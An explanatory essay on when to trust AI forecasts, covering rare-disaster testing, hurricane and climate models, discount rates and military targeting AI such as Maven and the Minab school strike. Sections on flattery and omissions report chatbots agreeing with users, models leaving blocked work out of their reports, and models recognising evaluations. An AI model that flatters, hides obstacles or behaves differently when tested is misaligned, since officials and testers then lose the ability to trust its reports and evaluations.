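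More capable models detected the growth but extended it too far. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, its answer mentioned that currency reform might stop it, but its central estimates still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high. Yes-or-no scoring hides this kind of mistake. If the question is whether cases will pass 1,000, a model that forecasts 5,000 and one that forecasts five million both answer yes and get the same score.

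In an epidemic, this mistake leads to too many warnings rather than too few. Merrill and colleagues note that the more capable models' high estimates were closer to the actual peaks in severe measles seasons and lost accuracy mainly in routine ones. A health agency that can prepare cheaply might accept that. In a housing bubble the disaster is the crash, so overestimating growth is the more dangerous error. The paper appeared in May 2026 and doesn't cover the newest models, but the fault was worse in the more capable models it tested, so a higher general score is no reason to assume that a newer model is free of it.

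Skill at forecasting common events carries over best to catastrophes that have to begin with such events. A pandemic starts with an outbreak, spreads between people and crosses borders, and tournaments can test forecasts of those early steps. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1 to 10 per cent, and whether a good forecasting record would have made the briefers more persuasive. Forecasts of the later steps remain guesswork, and errors multiply across steps. If a forecaster makes each of four steps 1.5 times too likely, the final probability is about five times too high.

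Because rare disasters provide few outcomes to check estimates against, researchers sometimes test AI on a substitute task. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses panels of language models to estimate cyber risks, and checks their calibration by having them predict how often AI agents succeed on hacking benchmarks. The average error was only about 5 or 6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the panels can predict benchmark results, but there is no comparable set of known outcomes for attacks that shut down a power grid.

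### Changed conditions and adaptive opponents

The rule of three holds only if future cases come from the same source as the past tests. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and they knew of no way to use a record from one environment to calculate reliability in another. A storm stronger than any on record, a new weapon or a new virus changes the environment. Language models also go out of date. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark on which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5 per cent over four years as the models' training data aged.

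A warning can change the outcome it predicts. If an alert leads a government to strengthen a dam and the dam then holds, the alert looks like a false alarm. A developer who trains the next model on that record will teach it to warn less. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) lists this kind of feedback, which it calls reflexivity, among the risks of AI forecasting.

A system's record on random tests is weaker evidence of its safety against attackers than against accidents, because attackers choose the inputs. Suppose a system that screens for attacks fails on one input in a million. Its owner needs about three million random tests without a failure to show that the rate is no higher. An attacker who has a copy of the system and tries three million random inputs has a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works. He can then reuse that input, and the system will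 fail against him almost every time, even though it hasn't changed and its published record is still accurate. A more useful test for such systems is to pay skilled people to look for failures and record how long they take. The result is still only a lower bound on what a better-funded attacker could do.

### Flattery and persuasion

Testimony is worth believing only if the source knows the answer and gives it honestly, and accuracy tests don't necessarily measure honesty.

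Chatbots tend to agree with the user. Suppose an adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, and an official who thinks an attack is 50 per cent likely tells it that she expects one. If the adviser always answers honestly, its agreement should raise her estimate to 90 per cent. If it takes her side in half of all cases regardless of the evidence and answers honestly in the rest, its agreement should raise her estimate only to 63 per cent. Its disagreement would be as informative as before, because it disagrees only when it is answering honestly. She would therefore do better to ask before giving her own view.

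A test with neutral questions would miss an AI's tendency to flatter its users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because it had made the model too flattering. The company later acknowledged that none of the tests it used to decide on the release had measured flattery.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is one more reason to give less weight to an AI's skill in debate when deciding whether to trust it, especially on rare disasters, where officials have no track record to consult and must rely on the quality of the argument. The finding doesn't show that the AI was dishonest, and a persuasive system could get people to leave a flood zone in time.

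### Omissions and models that recognise tests

An adviser can also mislead by leaving things out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention things that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

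An AI that doesn't report missing data could undermine a safety check, even if the same omission would be a small fault in office work. Suppose an AI reviews 40 river gauges each night. One night it reports no danger, without mentioning that three gauges sent no data. The official who reads the report will believe that all 40 rivers are calm. But the three unmeasured rivers are more likely than the others to be flooding, because floods destroy gauges. A record of such reports overstates how many tests the AI passed, so testers need to check its work as well as its summaries.

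OpenAI also reports in its system card, the published account of the models' safety tests, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). This weakens the inference from tests to real use, though it doesn't prove deception, because a model that recognises a test might still behave the same way. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but recognises 900 of them. If recognition could change its behaviour, only the other 100 are good evidence about real use, and the rule of three then allows a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, instead of 0.3 per cent. If it recognises all 1,000, the tests put no limit on the rate.

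An AI may find disaster tests especially easy to recognise because real disasters are rare. If developers simulate 10,000 catastrophes for every real one, a model that treated every catastrophe as a test would be right 99.99 per cent of the time. A partial remedy is to have the system forecast live cases for years without any power to act. This produces a record under real conditions, but the record will still include few disasters.

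### Are human advisers any better?

Human advisers have all these faults too. Officials tell ministers what they want to hear, contractors hide delays, and people behave better during inspections. People also have no track record on catastrophes. Officers who watch for a nuclear attack have handled false alarms but never a large real attack, and Tetlock and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had tested whether superforecasting teams could cope with extreme risks. In the catastrophe tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule of assuming that nothing would change.

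It would be unfair to demand three million clean tests from an AI and none from the people it would replace. The choice should depend on which would do less harm, and in many cases nobody knows. Even then, the two are not equivalent, because human advisers differ in whom they flatter and what they hide, so a minister can check one's advice against another's, while a fault in a widely used model appears in every office that uses it. People also have long experience of each other's vanity and ambition, and courts and inquiries can make a witness explain what she left out. People have much less experience of how an AI's honesty fails under pressure.

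How much evidence an AI needs also depends on what it is allowed to do. Suppose human forecasters miss one deadly surge in ten, an AI misses one in five, and their misses are unrelated. If either can trigger a warning, only one surge in 50 arrives without one, so adding the AI saves lives even though it is less reliable than the humans. The main drawback is extra false alarms, which can be measured well on quiet days. People may also relax because the AI is watching, and *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* notes that a forecast of low risk can encourage riskier behaviour. If a warning instead requires both to agree, 28 per cent of surges arrive without one. An AI with the power to cancel a human warning therefore needs a proven miss rate, and on a coast with one deadly surge a decade, showing that this rate is below 1 per cent would take 3,000 years.

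## Should people defer to AI on weather and climate risk?

There is a strong case for deferring to AI on much of the weather, because forecasters can test a model thousands of times a year and learn within days whether it was right. The case is weaker for long-range climate projections, which can't be tested this way. How much to spend on preventing climate change depends partly on how much people today should give up for people in the future, so skill at forecasting gives no reason to defer to AI on climate policy.

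### How AI weather models learn

Physics-based and AI weather models usually start with the same kind of estimate of the current atmosphere. A physics-based model then solves equations for air, heat and moisture one short step at a time, while an AI model predicts each step using what it learned from past weather. In training, the AI model predicts the state of the atmosphere, often six hours ahead, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The trained model can forecast ten days ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

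The past weather used to train AI models comes mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere since 1940 by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. ERA5 is too coarse to capture a hurricane's strongest winds. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) explains that Google DeepMind got round this by also training its model on records of past hurricanes' positions and wind speeds. One AI model's good record is no reason to trust another. The European Centre's own AI model predicted tracks well in 2025, but it predicted wind speed no better than a simple baseline built from past storms. A correction introduced in August 2026 cut its wind speed error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

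AI models also need much less computing power. The US weather agency NOAA estimates that the AI version of its global model uses 0.3 per cent of the computing power of the physics-based version. DeepMind could therefore offer up to 1,000 versions of each hurricane forecast in 2026, up from 50 the year before, which may help forecasters spot unlikely but dangerous outcomes. But most AI models depend on physics-based systems for their training data and starting estimates, so a weather service that shut down its physics-based system to save money would lose both. Developers have, however, begun to build AI models that forecast directly from observations.

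### DeepMind against the National Hurricane Center

The table gives the average errors of the Center's official forecasts and DeepMind's in 2025. The figures come from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) and are converted to kilometres.

| Average error in 2025 | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, official | 58 km | 91 km | 151 km | 312 km |
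| Atlantic track, DeepMind | 49 km | 77 km | 123 km | 321 km |
| Eastern Pacific track, official | 51 km | 76 km | 97 km | 207 km |
| Eastern Pacific track, DeepMind | 51 km | 72 km | 84 km | 162 km |
| Atlantic wind speed, official | 17 km/h | 24 km/h | 27 km/h | 38 km/h |
| Atlantic wind speed, DeepMind | 17 km/h | 23 km/h | 27 km/h | 41 km/h |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, official | 15 km/h | 19 km/h | 19 km/h | 26 km/h |
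| Eastern Pacific wind speed, DeepMind | 16 km/h | 21 km/h | 24 km/h | 31 km/h |

DeepMind's error in forecasting storm tracks was 18 per cent smaller than that of the official forecasts three days ahead in the Atlantic, and 22 per cent smaller five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. The official track forecasts were slightly better five days ahead in the Atlantic, but that comparison is based on only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same storms. On wind speed, the two were about equally accurate in the Atlantic, and the official forecasts were better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

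The forecasters could consult the model, so these figures don't compare people alone with a machine. In the eastern Pacific, they would have predicted tracks two or more days ahead better by copying it. As in many of the experiments on human-AI teams, people with AI did worse than AI alone. But 2025 was the first season in which the Center used these AI models in live forecasting, and nobody knew in advance which of a dozen models would do best. The top model in a single season often does best partly by luck, so a second season is better evidence.

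DeepMind led again in 2026. Local 10 reports preliminary figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, for Atlantic and Pacific storms up to 6 September. DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30 per cent more accurate than the official ones at five days, and its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. A consensus method that corrects several models for their past errors had the most accurate wind speed forecasts. DeepMind's track forecasts were still ahead in mid-October, according to Lowry. Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific, because the Atlantic produced only ten named storms and one hurricane, Isaias, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

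In his interview with the National Weather Service, Hogsett said that the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any single model. His claim does not hold for track accuracy in the 2025 figures, but he has a better case on consistency. A model's forecast can swing back and forth every six hours, and a county cannot keep starting and cancelling an evacuation. The Center changes its forecasts gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy in return. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest track errors overall, but they jumped about while the Center's moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

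The Center's forecasters use AI as one source of guidance among several. They tested the models with outside partners before relying on them, and Hogsett values AI partly because its errors differ from those of physics-based models. The official forecast may be worth combining with DeepMind's for the same reason. Its five-day track error in the eastern Pacific was 1.28 times DeepMind's, so giving it some weight would help if the correlation between the two forecasts' errors was below about 0.78.

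Forecasters also help to predict rapid intensification, a rise in a storm's wind speed of at least 56 km/h within a day. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts detected more cases of it from 2023 to 2025 than the models they were compared with, though DeepMind's had been available only since 2025. That year, DeepMind's set of forecasts was the best probabilistic aid for rapid intensification two to three days ahead but did poorly at shorter range, according to Local 10. A forecaster therefore has good reason to start from DeepMind's track forecast and depart from it only when she can say why, but she has no comparable reason to prefer its wind speed forecasts.

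### Can AI forecast weather that breaks records?

An AI model could forecast well on average and still fail on weather more extreme than anything in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this globally in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published in April. For each place and calendar month, they found the hottest, coldest and windiest conditions in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then looked for cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. They found about 163,000 heat records over land in 2020, counting each map square and time separately.

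Three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly beat the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast on ordinary weather. On record heat, cold and wind, the physics-based forecast did better at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The researchers concluded that the AI models behave as if their training data loosely limited how extreme a forecast could be, a limit the equations of physics don't have. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Fischer calling the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

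Other researchers objected that judging forecasts only on events that turned out to be extreme is misleading. Suppose that tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42°C, and the record is 41. Developers train models like GraphCast to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average, 40. That forecast is 2 degrees too low whenever the record is broken, and it never predicts a record, although a third of such days set one. Someone who always forecast 42 would be exactly right on the record days, but 2 degrees too high on another third of days and 4 degrees too high on the rest.

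Statisticians call this reward for exaggeration the forecaster's dilemma. Selecting extreme cases can also produce errors that grow with the size of the record, because more extreme cases lie further above an average forecast, even if that average is the best anyone could calculate. The European Centre's high-resolution forecast is one possible version of the weather rather than an average, so it can produce a 42 where an averaging model would not.

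Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran extra checks. They counted false alarms as well as misses, and they looked separately at cases where GraphCast and the physics-based forecast had both predicted a record. The physics-based forecast still did better, which is good evidence that it didn't do so only by exaggerating. But their main comparison scored the AI models against ERA5 and the physics-based forecast against the European Centre's operational analysis, the Centre's best estimate of current conditions. When they scored both against the same reference, they used the operational analysis, which comes from the physics-based system itself.

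*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) used one statistical method to turn every model's forecasts into probabilities, then scored those forecasts on all cases, including those where nothing extreme happened. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at record-breaking thresholds. But the researchers fitted their method to the same data they used for scoring. Their result therefore measures how much useful information the AI forecasts contained, which is more than a forecaster could have extracted at the time.

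Newer AI systems avoid the problem with averages by producing an ensemble instead of a single forecast. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) compared two of these systems with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of record temperatures were higher than all 50 forecasts in the physics-based ensemble. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the share was 9 to 17 per cent. London's record temperature on 19 July 2022 was higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, even 12 hours ahead, while the AI systems gave a substantial probability to temperatures near it.

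The share of missed records is weaker evidence than it looks, because it again counts only record-breaking days, and an ensemble that exaggerated heat would miss few of those. A standard statistical correction cut the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9 to 16 per cent, about the same as WeatherNext 2's. But the corrected forecasts predicted too many records, as only 72 occurred for every 100 that their probabilities implied. The figure was 97 for WeatherNext 2 and 148 for the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, which predicted too few.

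Brier scores over all cases are a fairer test, and WeatherNext 2 also did better on them. Three days ahead, its score for records was 24 per cent better than the uncorrected ensemble's, while the corrected ensemble's was 14 per cent better.

These results depend on which data researchers treat as the truth. Wessel and colleagues counted 795,818 heat records in the European Centre's operational analysis and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, WeatherNext 2's advantage was inconsistent. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, a more independent check, it beat the physics-based ensemble by 10 per cent at three days ahead and 19 per cent at three and a half. But about half of the station records were hotter than anything in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based one. A city that prepared only for the hottest forecast would often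 have been underprepared.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, October 2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind up to ten days ahead. When forecasts were scored against ERA5, the AI systems' lead on heat grew as the researchers raised the threshold beyond the old record. Two days ahead, the AI systems' error scores were 18 to 34 per cent lower than the physics-based ensemble's at the old record, and 55 to 62 per cent lower at a threshold far above it.

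Only 28 cases passed that higher threshold, though, and most of the gain came from cases below it. The physics-based ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times too often. On the 28 cases that passed, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 18 per cent worse than the physics-based ones. Avoiding false alarms is a useful skill, especially if false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, but it does not help predict the heatwaves that occur.

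On wind, the AI systems' advantage was smaller, and it shrank for more extreme records and longer lead times. At the most extreme threshold and a ten-day lead time, only one of the four systems was still ahead of the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2 and one other system had fallen slightly behind, and a small version of GenCast was behind throughout.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also reran the April comparison of single forecasts for 2020 on a coarser map. They measured the same forecasts, for the same list of records, against both ERA5 and the operational analysis. On record heat and cold two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than the physics-based forecast when measured against ERA5, but the physics-based forecast had the smallest errors when measured against the operational analysis. On record wind, the physics-based forecast had smaller errors with either reference.

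At least on the evidence from 2022, then, current AI ensembles can forecast record heat. A forecaster who expects an exceptional windstorm still has good reason to consult a physics-based model. Neither October paper tested rainfall, which causes many of the worst floods. The tests also do not show how AI would handle conditions that are new everywhere, because a local record can resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data.

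### Why climate projections are different

A weather forecast depends mostly on the current state of the atmosphere, whereas a climate projection describes typical weather decades ahead if greenhouse gas emissions follow a particular path. Carbon dioxide levels barely change in ten days, so a model can forecast next week's weather extremely well without learning how the atmosphere responds when those levels double.

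A projection for 2080 also gets only one test, which comes too late to be useful. Even then, the test is fair only if emissions follow the assumed path. Physics-based climate models have a modest track record. Most projections published since the 1970s predicted later global warming fairly well, once researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions. AI models are too new to have such a record. Developers can test them on past decades, but the developers already have the data for those decades, and the warming so far is small compared with what high emissions could cause.

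Researchers mainly use AI in long-range projection to imitate physics-based climate models. A climate emulator is a fast model trained on a slower climate model's output or on historical data. It lets researchers explore many more emission paths or run the same path many times. Developers usually test an emulator by checking whether it can reproduce climate model simulations that were held back from training. In the ClimateBench benchmark, for example, developers train emulators on a Norwegian climate model's simulations of low and high emissions, then test them on a path in between. On this benchmark, a simple rule that scales each region's warming with the global average has predicted temperature better than a large neural network. This test is also fairly easy, because the middle path lies within the range of the training examples. Very high emissions or a sudden attempt to cool the planet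 would be harder tests.

Some emulators simulate the atmosphere step by step, as weather models do. Their developers also check whether the simulation stays stable for decades, whether air and water appear from nowhere, and whether averages and extremes look right. The most informative tests change one cause at a time. The Ai2 Climate Emulator, from the Allen Institute for AI, reproduced global temperature trends over the past 80 years when given observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. But its responses were not entirely realistic when its developers changed sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately. The two had risen together in the historical data, so the emulator could match history without separating their effects, but it would need to separate them to project a future in which they don't rise together in the same way.

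Shorter outlooks let us test emulators against the real world. Forecasters at Colorado State University (2026) added the Ai2 emulator to the guidance for their 2026 hurricane season outlook. Most of the guidance pointed to a somewhat below-normal Atlantic season, and the season was below normal. This is only one result, and the season was easy to predict because forecasters already expected a strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes. Ten or twenty such outlooks would be useful evidence about emulators' seasonal forecasts, but not about their projections for 2080.

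Even a perfect emulator has the faults of the model it copies. Climate models disagree about how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. If a climate model gives 4°C and the truth is 3°C, an emulator tested against that model can match it exactly and still be 1°C too high. It can be reasonable to defer to an emulator about what the original model would predict, but whether to believe the original model depends on other evidence, such as the physics behind it and how well it reproduces the observed climate.

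### Why a perfect forecast does not set climate policy

Suppose an AI could predict with certainty that a city will suffer flood damage of 1,000 billion dollars in 100 years unless it builds a sea wall now. To decide how much the wall is worth, economists convert the future loss into a present value, using a discount rate r:

present value = loss / (1 + r)^years

Discounted at 1.4 per cent a year, the loss is worth 1,000 / 1.014¹⁰⁰, or about 249 billion dollars today. At 5 per cent, it is worth 7.6 billion. If the wall costs 50 billion, the city should build it only if the discount rate is below about 3 per cent.

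A better forecast of the damage would not settle its present value, which also depends on the discount rate. If forecasters could say only that a loss 100 years from now would be between 500 and 1,500 billion dollars, the highest present value would be three times the lowest at any given rate. Lowering the rate from 5 per cent to 1.4 per cent would multiply the present value by 33.

A standard formula, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, breaks the discount rate into parts:

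r = δ + ηg

Here δ is how much less people's welfare counts for each year later they live, g is the growth rate of income per person, and η is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government used roughly δ = 0.1 per cent, η = 1 and g = 1.3 per cent, which give a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. Values of δ = 1 per cent, η = 2 and g = 2 per cent give 5 per cent. An AI could help forecast growth, but δ is a judgement about how much future people matter, and η is partly a judgement about how much priority the poor should have over the rich.

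Economists such as William Nordhaus prefer to base the rate on market returns, which an AI could also help to estimate. There is a good argument for this. If investments earn 5 per cent a year, 7.6 billion dollars invested today would grow to 1,000 billion in a century, enough to compensate the flood's victims in full. Spending 50 billion on a wall would then waste money that could have made them richer. But this works only if somebody makes the investment, leaves it alone for 100 years and gives the proceeds to the people who are flooded. Money cannot fully compensate someone who drowns. We can use market returns to estimate what the wall's money could earn elsewhere, but not to decide whether the city owes its future residents protection.

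Compromising between the two rates still requires a value judgement, because the result depends on which figures the city averages. Averaging the rates gives 3.2 per cent, which makes the loss worth about 43 billion dollars today, so the city should not build the wall. Averaging the two present values gives about 128 billion dollars, so the city should build it.

An official who asks an AI how much to spend on sea defences will therefore get an answer that depends on a discount rate, even if the AI does not mention one. She would learn more by asking for the results at several rates, along with the values of δ and η behind each. Choosing among the rates is a value judgement, like choosing the threshold for a warning.

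## What happens when armies rely on AI for intelligence and targets?

An army that bombs a building on the advice of software can't undo the strike and may not learn for months who was inside, whereas forecasters learn within days whether an AI model was right about a hurricane. Armies therefore mostly present their targeting AI as decision support, meaning it gathers information and suggests actions while people decide whether to attack.

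### What Maven does

The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes for the US armed forces. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to search drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Maven can then list possible targets, rank them by importance, identify the best-placed unit to attack each one, and propose a weapon and a line of attack. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

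Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* sets out the steps in US targeting, as described by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*:

1. A commander asks for targeting options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools.
3. A specialist matches weapons to targets.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes.
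5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff send orders to the units that will attack.

Maven speeds up at least some of these steps. According to Defense One, Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the 2026 war with Iran, also said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. But people can stop a mistaken strike only if they have information that reveals the mistake. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the lawyer and the planners will assess the strike as if the target were a barracks.

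Accounts differ on how much of this work a chatbot does. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir had built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps staff operate the rest of Maven and does not recommend targets directly. Defense One's account is more plausible, because Maven could already combine data and assess damage before it included a language model. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work in a dispute over who should set limits on such systems.

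### The military case

Cooper said that AI tools let commanders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". A mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away within ten minutes, so an analyst who takes an hour to locate it will be too late. According to Klare, US officials also credit Maven's speed with preventing Iran from rebuilding the forces it lost.

AI can also process more data than people could look at. In Ukraine, AI processes over 50,000 front-line video streams a month, according to a deputy defence minister cited by Chatham House. If each stream lasted an hour, watching them all would take more than 300 people working full time.

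The claim that AI makes fewer mistakes has less support. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures became public in 2024, so today's software may do much better. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early Maven software reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm increased after US forces introduced the software there in December 2017. But the US had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, and the number of strikes that used Maven is secret, so the increase doesn't show that AI made things worse.

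Shabibi also describes a 2019 US raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander also needed to know whether the people inside were a threat.

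Even if AI lowers the error rate, an army that attacks more targets may make more mistakes. Suppose human analysts find 100 targets a day and get 2 per cent wrong, while AI allows 1,000 attacks a day with 1 per cent wrong. Mistaken strikes would rise from 2 to 10 a day. A commander could reply that the total over the whole war matters more, and that an enemy who loses his weapons in the first week may stop fighting sooner. This is the best argument for speed, but it works only if destroying more targets shortens the war. Defense One cites Joshi's complaint that the US campaign lacked a "causal mechanism" connecting its targets to its aims.

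### How long could reviewers spend on each target?

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, a pace that RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes as unmatched in modern US history. One person checking 1,000 targets in sequence over those 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. The table shows how many people a longer check would require.

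| Time per target | Reviewers working at any moment | Total staff on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 1 | 3 |
| 20 minutes | 14 | 42 |
| 2 hours | 83 | 250 |

These are small numbers for a military with thousands of intelligence analysts. The average pace was also lower after the first day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. With five people on duty around the clock, each target could have had a 20-minute review.

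The 86-second figure is an average and doesn't show that anyone approved a target that quickly. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the US has compiled its list of fixed targets in the region over decades, and that people would have looked at them again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The argument for speed is therefore much weaker for buildings than for missile launchers, because an army can check a building months before a war starts and still attack it in the first hour.

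Longer reviews also achieve little if the reviewers have the wrong information. A reviewer may judge a building more accurately after one minute with a recent photograph than after 20 minutes with an old one.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the US and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other counts are higher. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives Iranian state media's figure of at least 168, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175.

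The school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its site had once been part of the base, according to The New York Times (2026). Defense One reports that the fence separating them was built between 2013 and 2016. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, adds that satellite images showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings years before the attack. The main US targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility.

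At least one American analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but used a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. According to a letter to the defense secretary published by Senator Kaine's office, the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

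Other checks could have caught the mistake. Analysts can re-examine the intelligence behind a target in a step called target vetting, but the step is optional and it is unclear whether anyone requested it. One former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. The software that staff used to develop targets also displayed warnings about old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In a CNN report carried by the TV station KEYT, sources said senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets.

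Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site either. A Bloomberg investigation, as reported by EconoTimes, linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. ProPublica reports that, the year before, Trump administration officials had derailed a wider plan to reduce civilian deaths.

### Did AI cause the strike?

Nobody has established that AI caused the Minab strike. In March, US officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled the target list, and argued that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since even an internet search could have found the school. RUSI also blames human error, but thinks AI tools almost certainly played some part in preparing the attack.

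Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, gives AI a larger role. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site and that some staff had put too much confidence in its recommendations. This would be a case of automation bias, which experiments have found in much less dangerous tasks. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

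If Bloomberg's sources are right, AI was involved in the strike, but the strike might have happened without it. The wrong entry was already in the database, and armies bombed the wrong buildings because of old information long before Maven. When US aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the US government blamed outdated maps and databases. To show that the Minab strike would not have happened without Maven, investigators would have to show that a slower process would have caught the error. An officer who spent hours compiling the list by hand might have looked up a recent image, but several unhurried reviews before the war had missed the school.

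Even so, blaming people instead of Maven does not justify how they used it. They had no reason to defer to Maven about a change that nobody had entered in the database, just as a doctor has no reason to defer to a diagnostic program about an unrecorded allergy. The warnings about old intelligence showed which recommendations deserved less trust. Commanders who bypassed those warnings relied on Maven too much, even if the software worked as designed.

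Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has also tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. These checks could help a lot if the AI consults sources outside the database. Some targeting experts have suggested automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, which might well have revealed the school.

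But a better warning is useful only if commanders act on it, and they reportedly bypassed the old ones. If the new check flagged a third of 1,000 targets on the first day of a war, commanders in a hurry would have more than 300 warnings to deal with. It would be safer to keep a flagged building off the target list until someone has examined a recent image of it.

Military staff also need to learn why a recommendation from Maven was wrong if they are to know how far to trust the next one. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports, citing CNN, that by early July military leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a strike of this importance. CNN's sources said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews with those involved, although the information could have helped commanders who were still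 launching strikes. One source said the review could not run alongside an independent investigation.

### The Chinese ship

The false information at Minab was already in the database, but a chatbot can also produce false information itself. CNN reported in September 2026 that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a chatbot's mistake.

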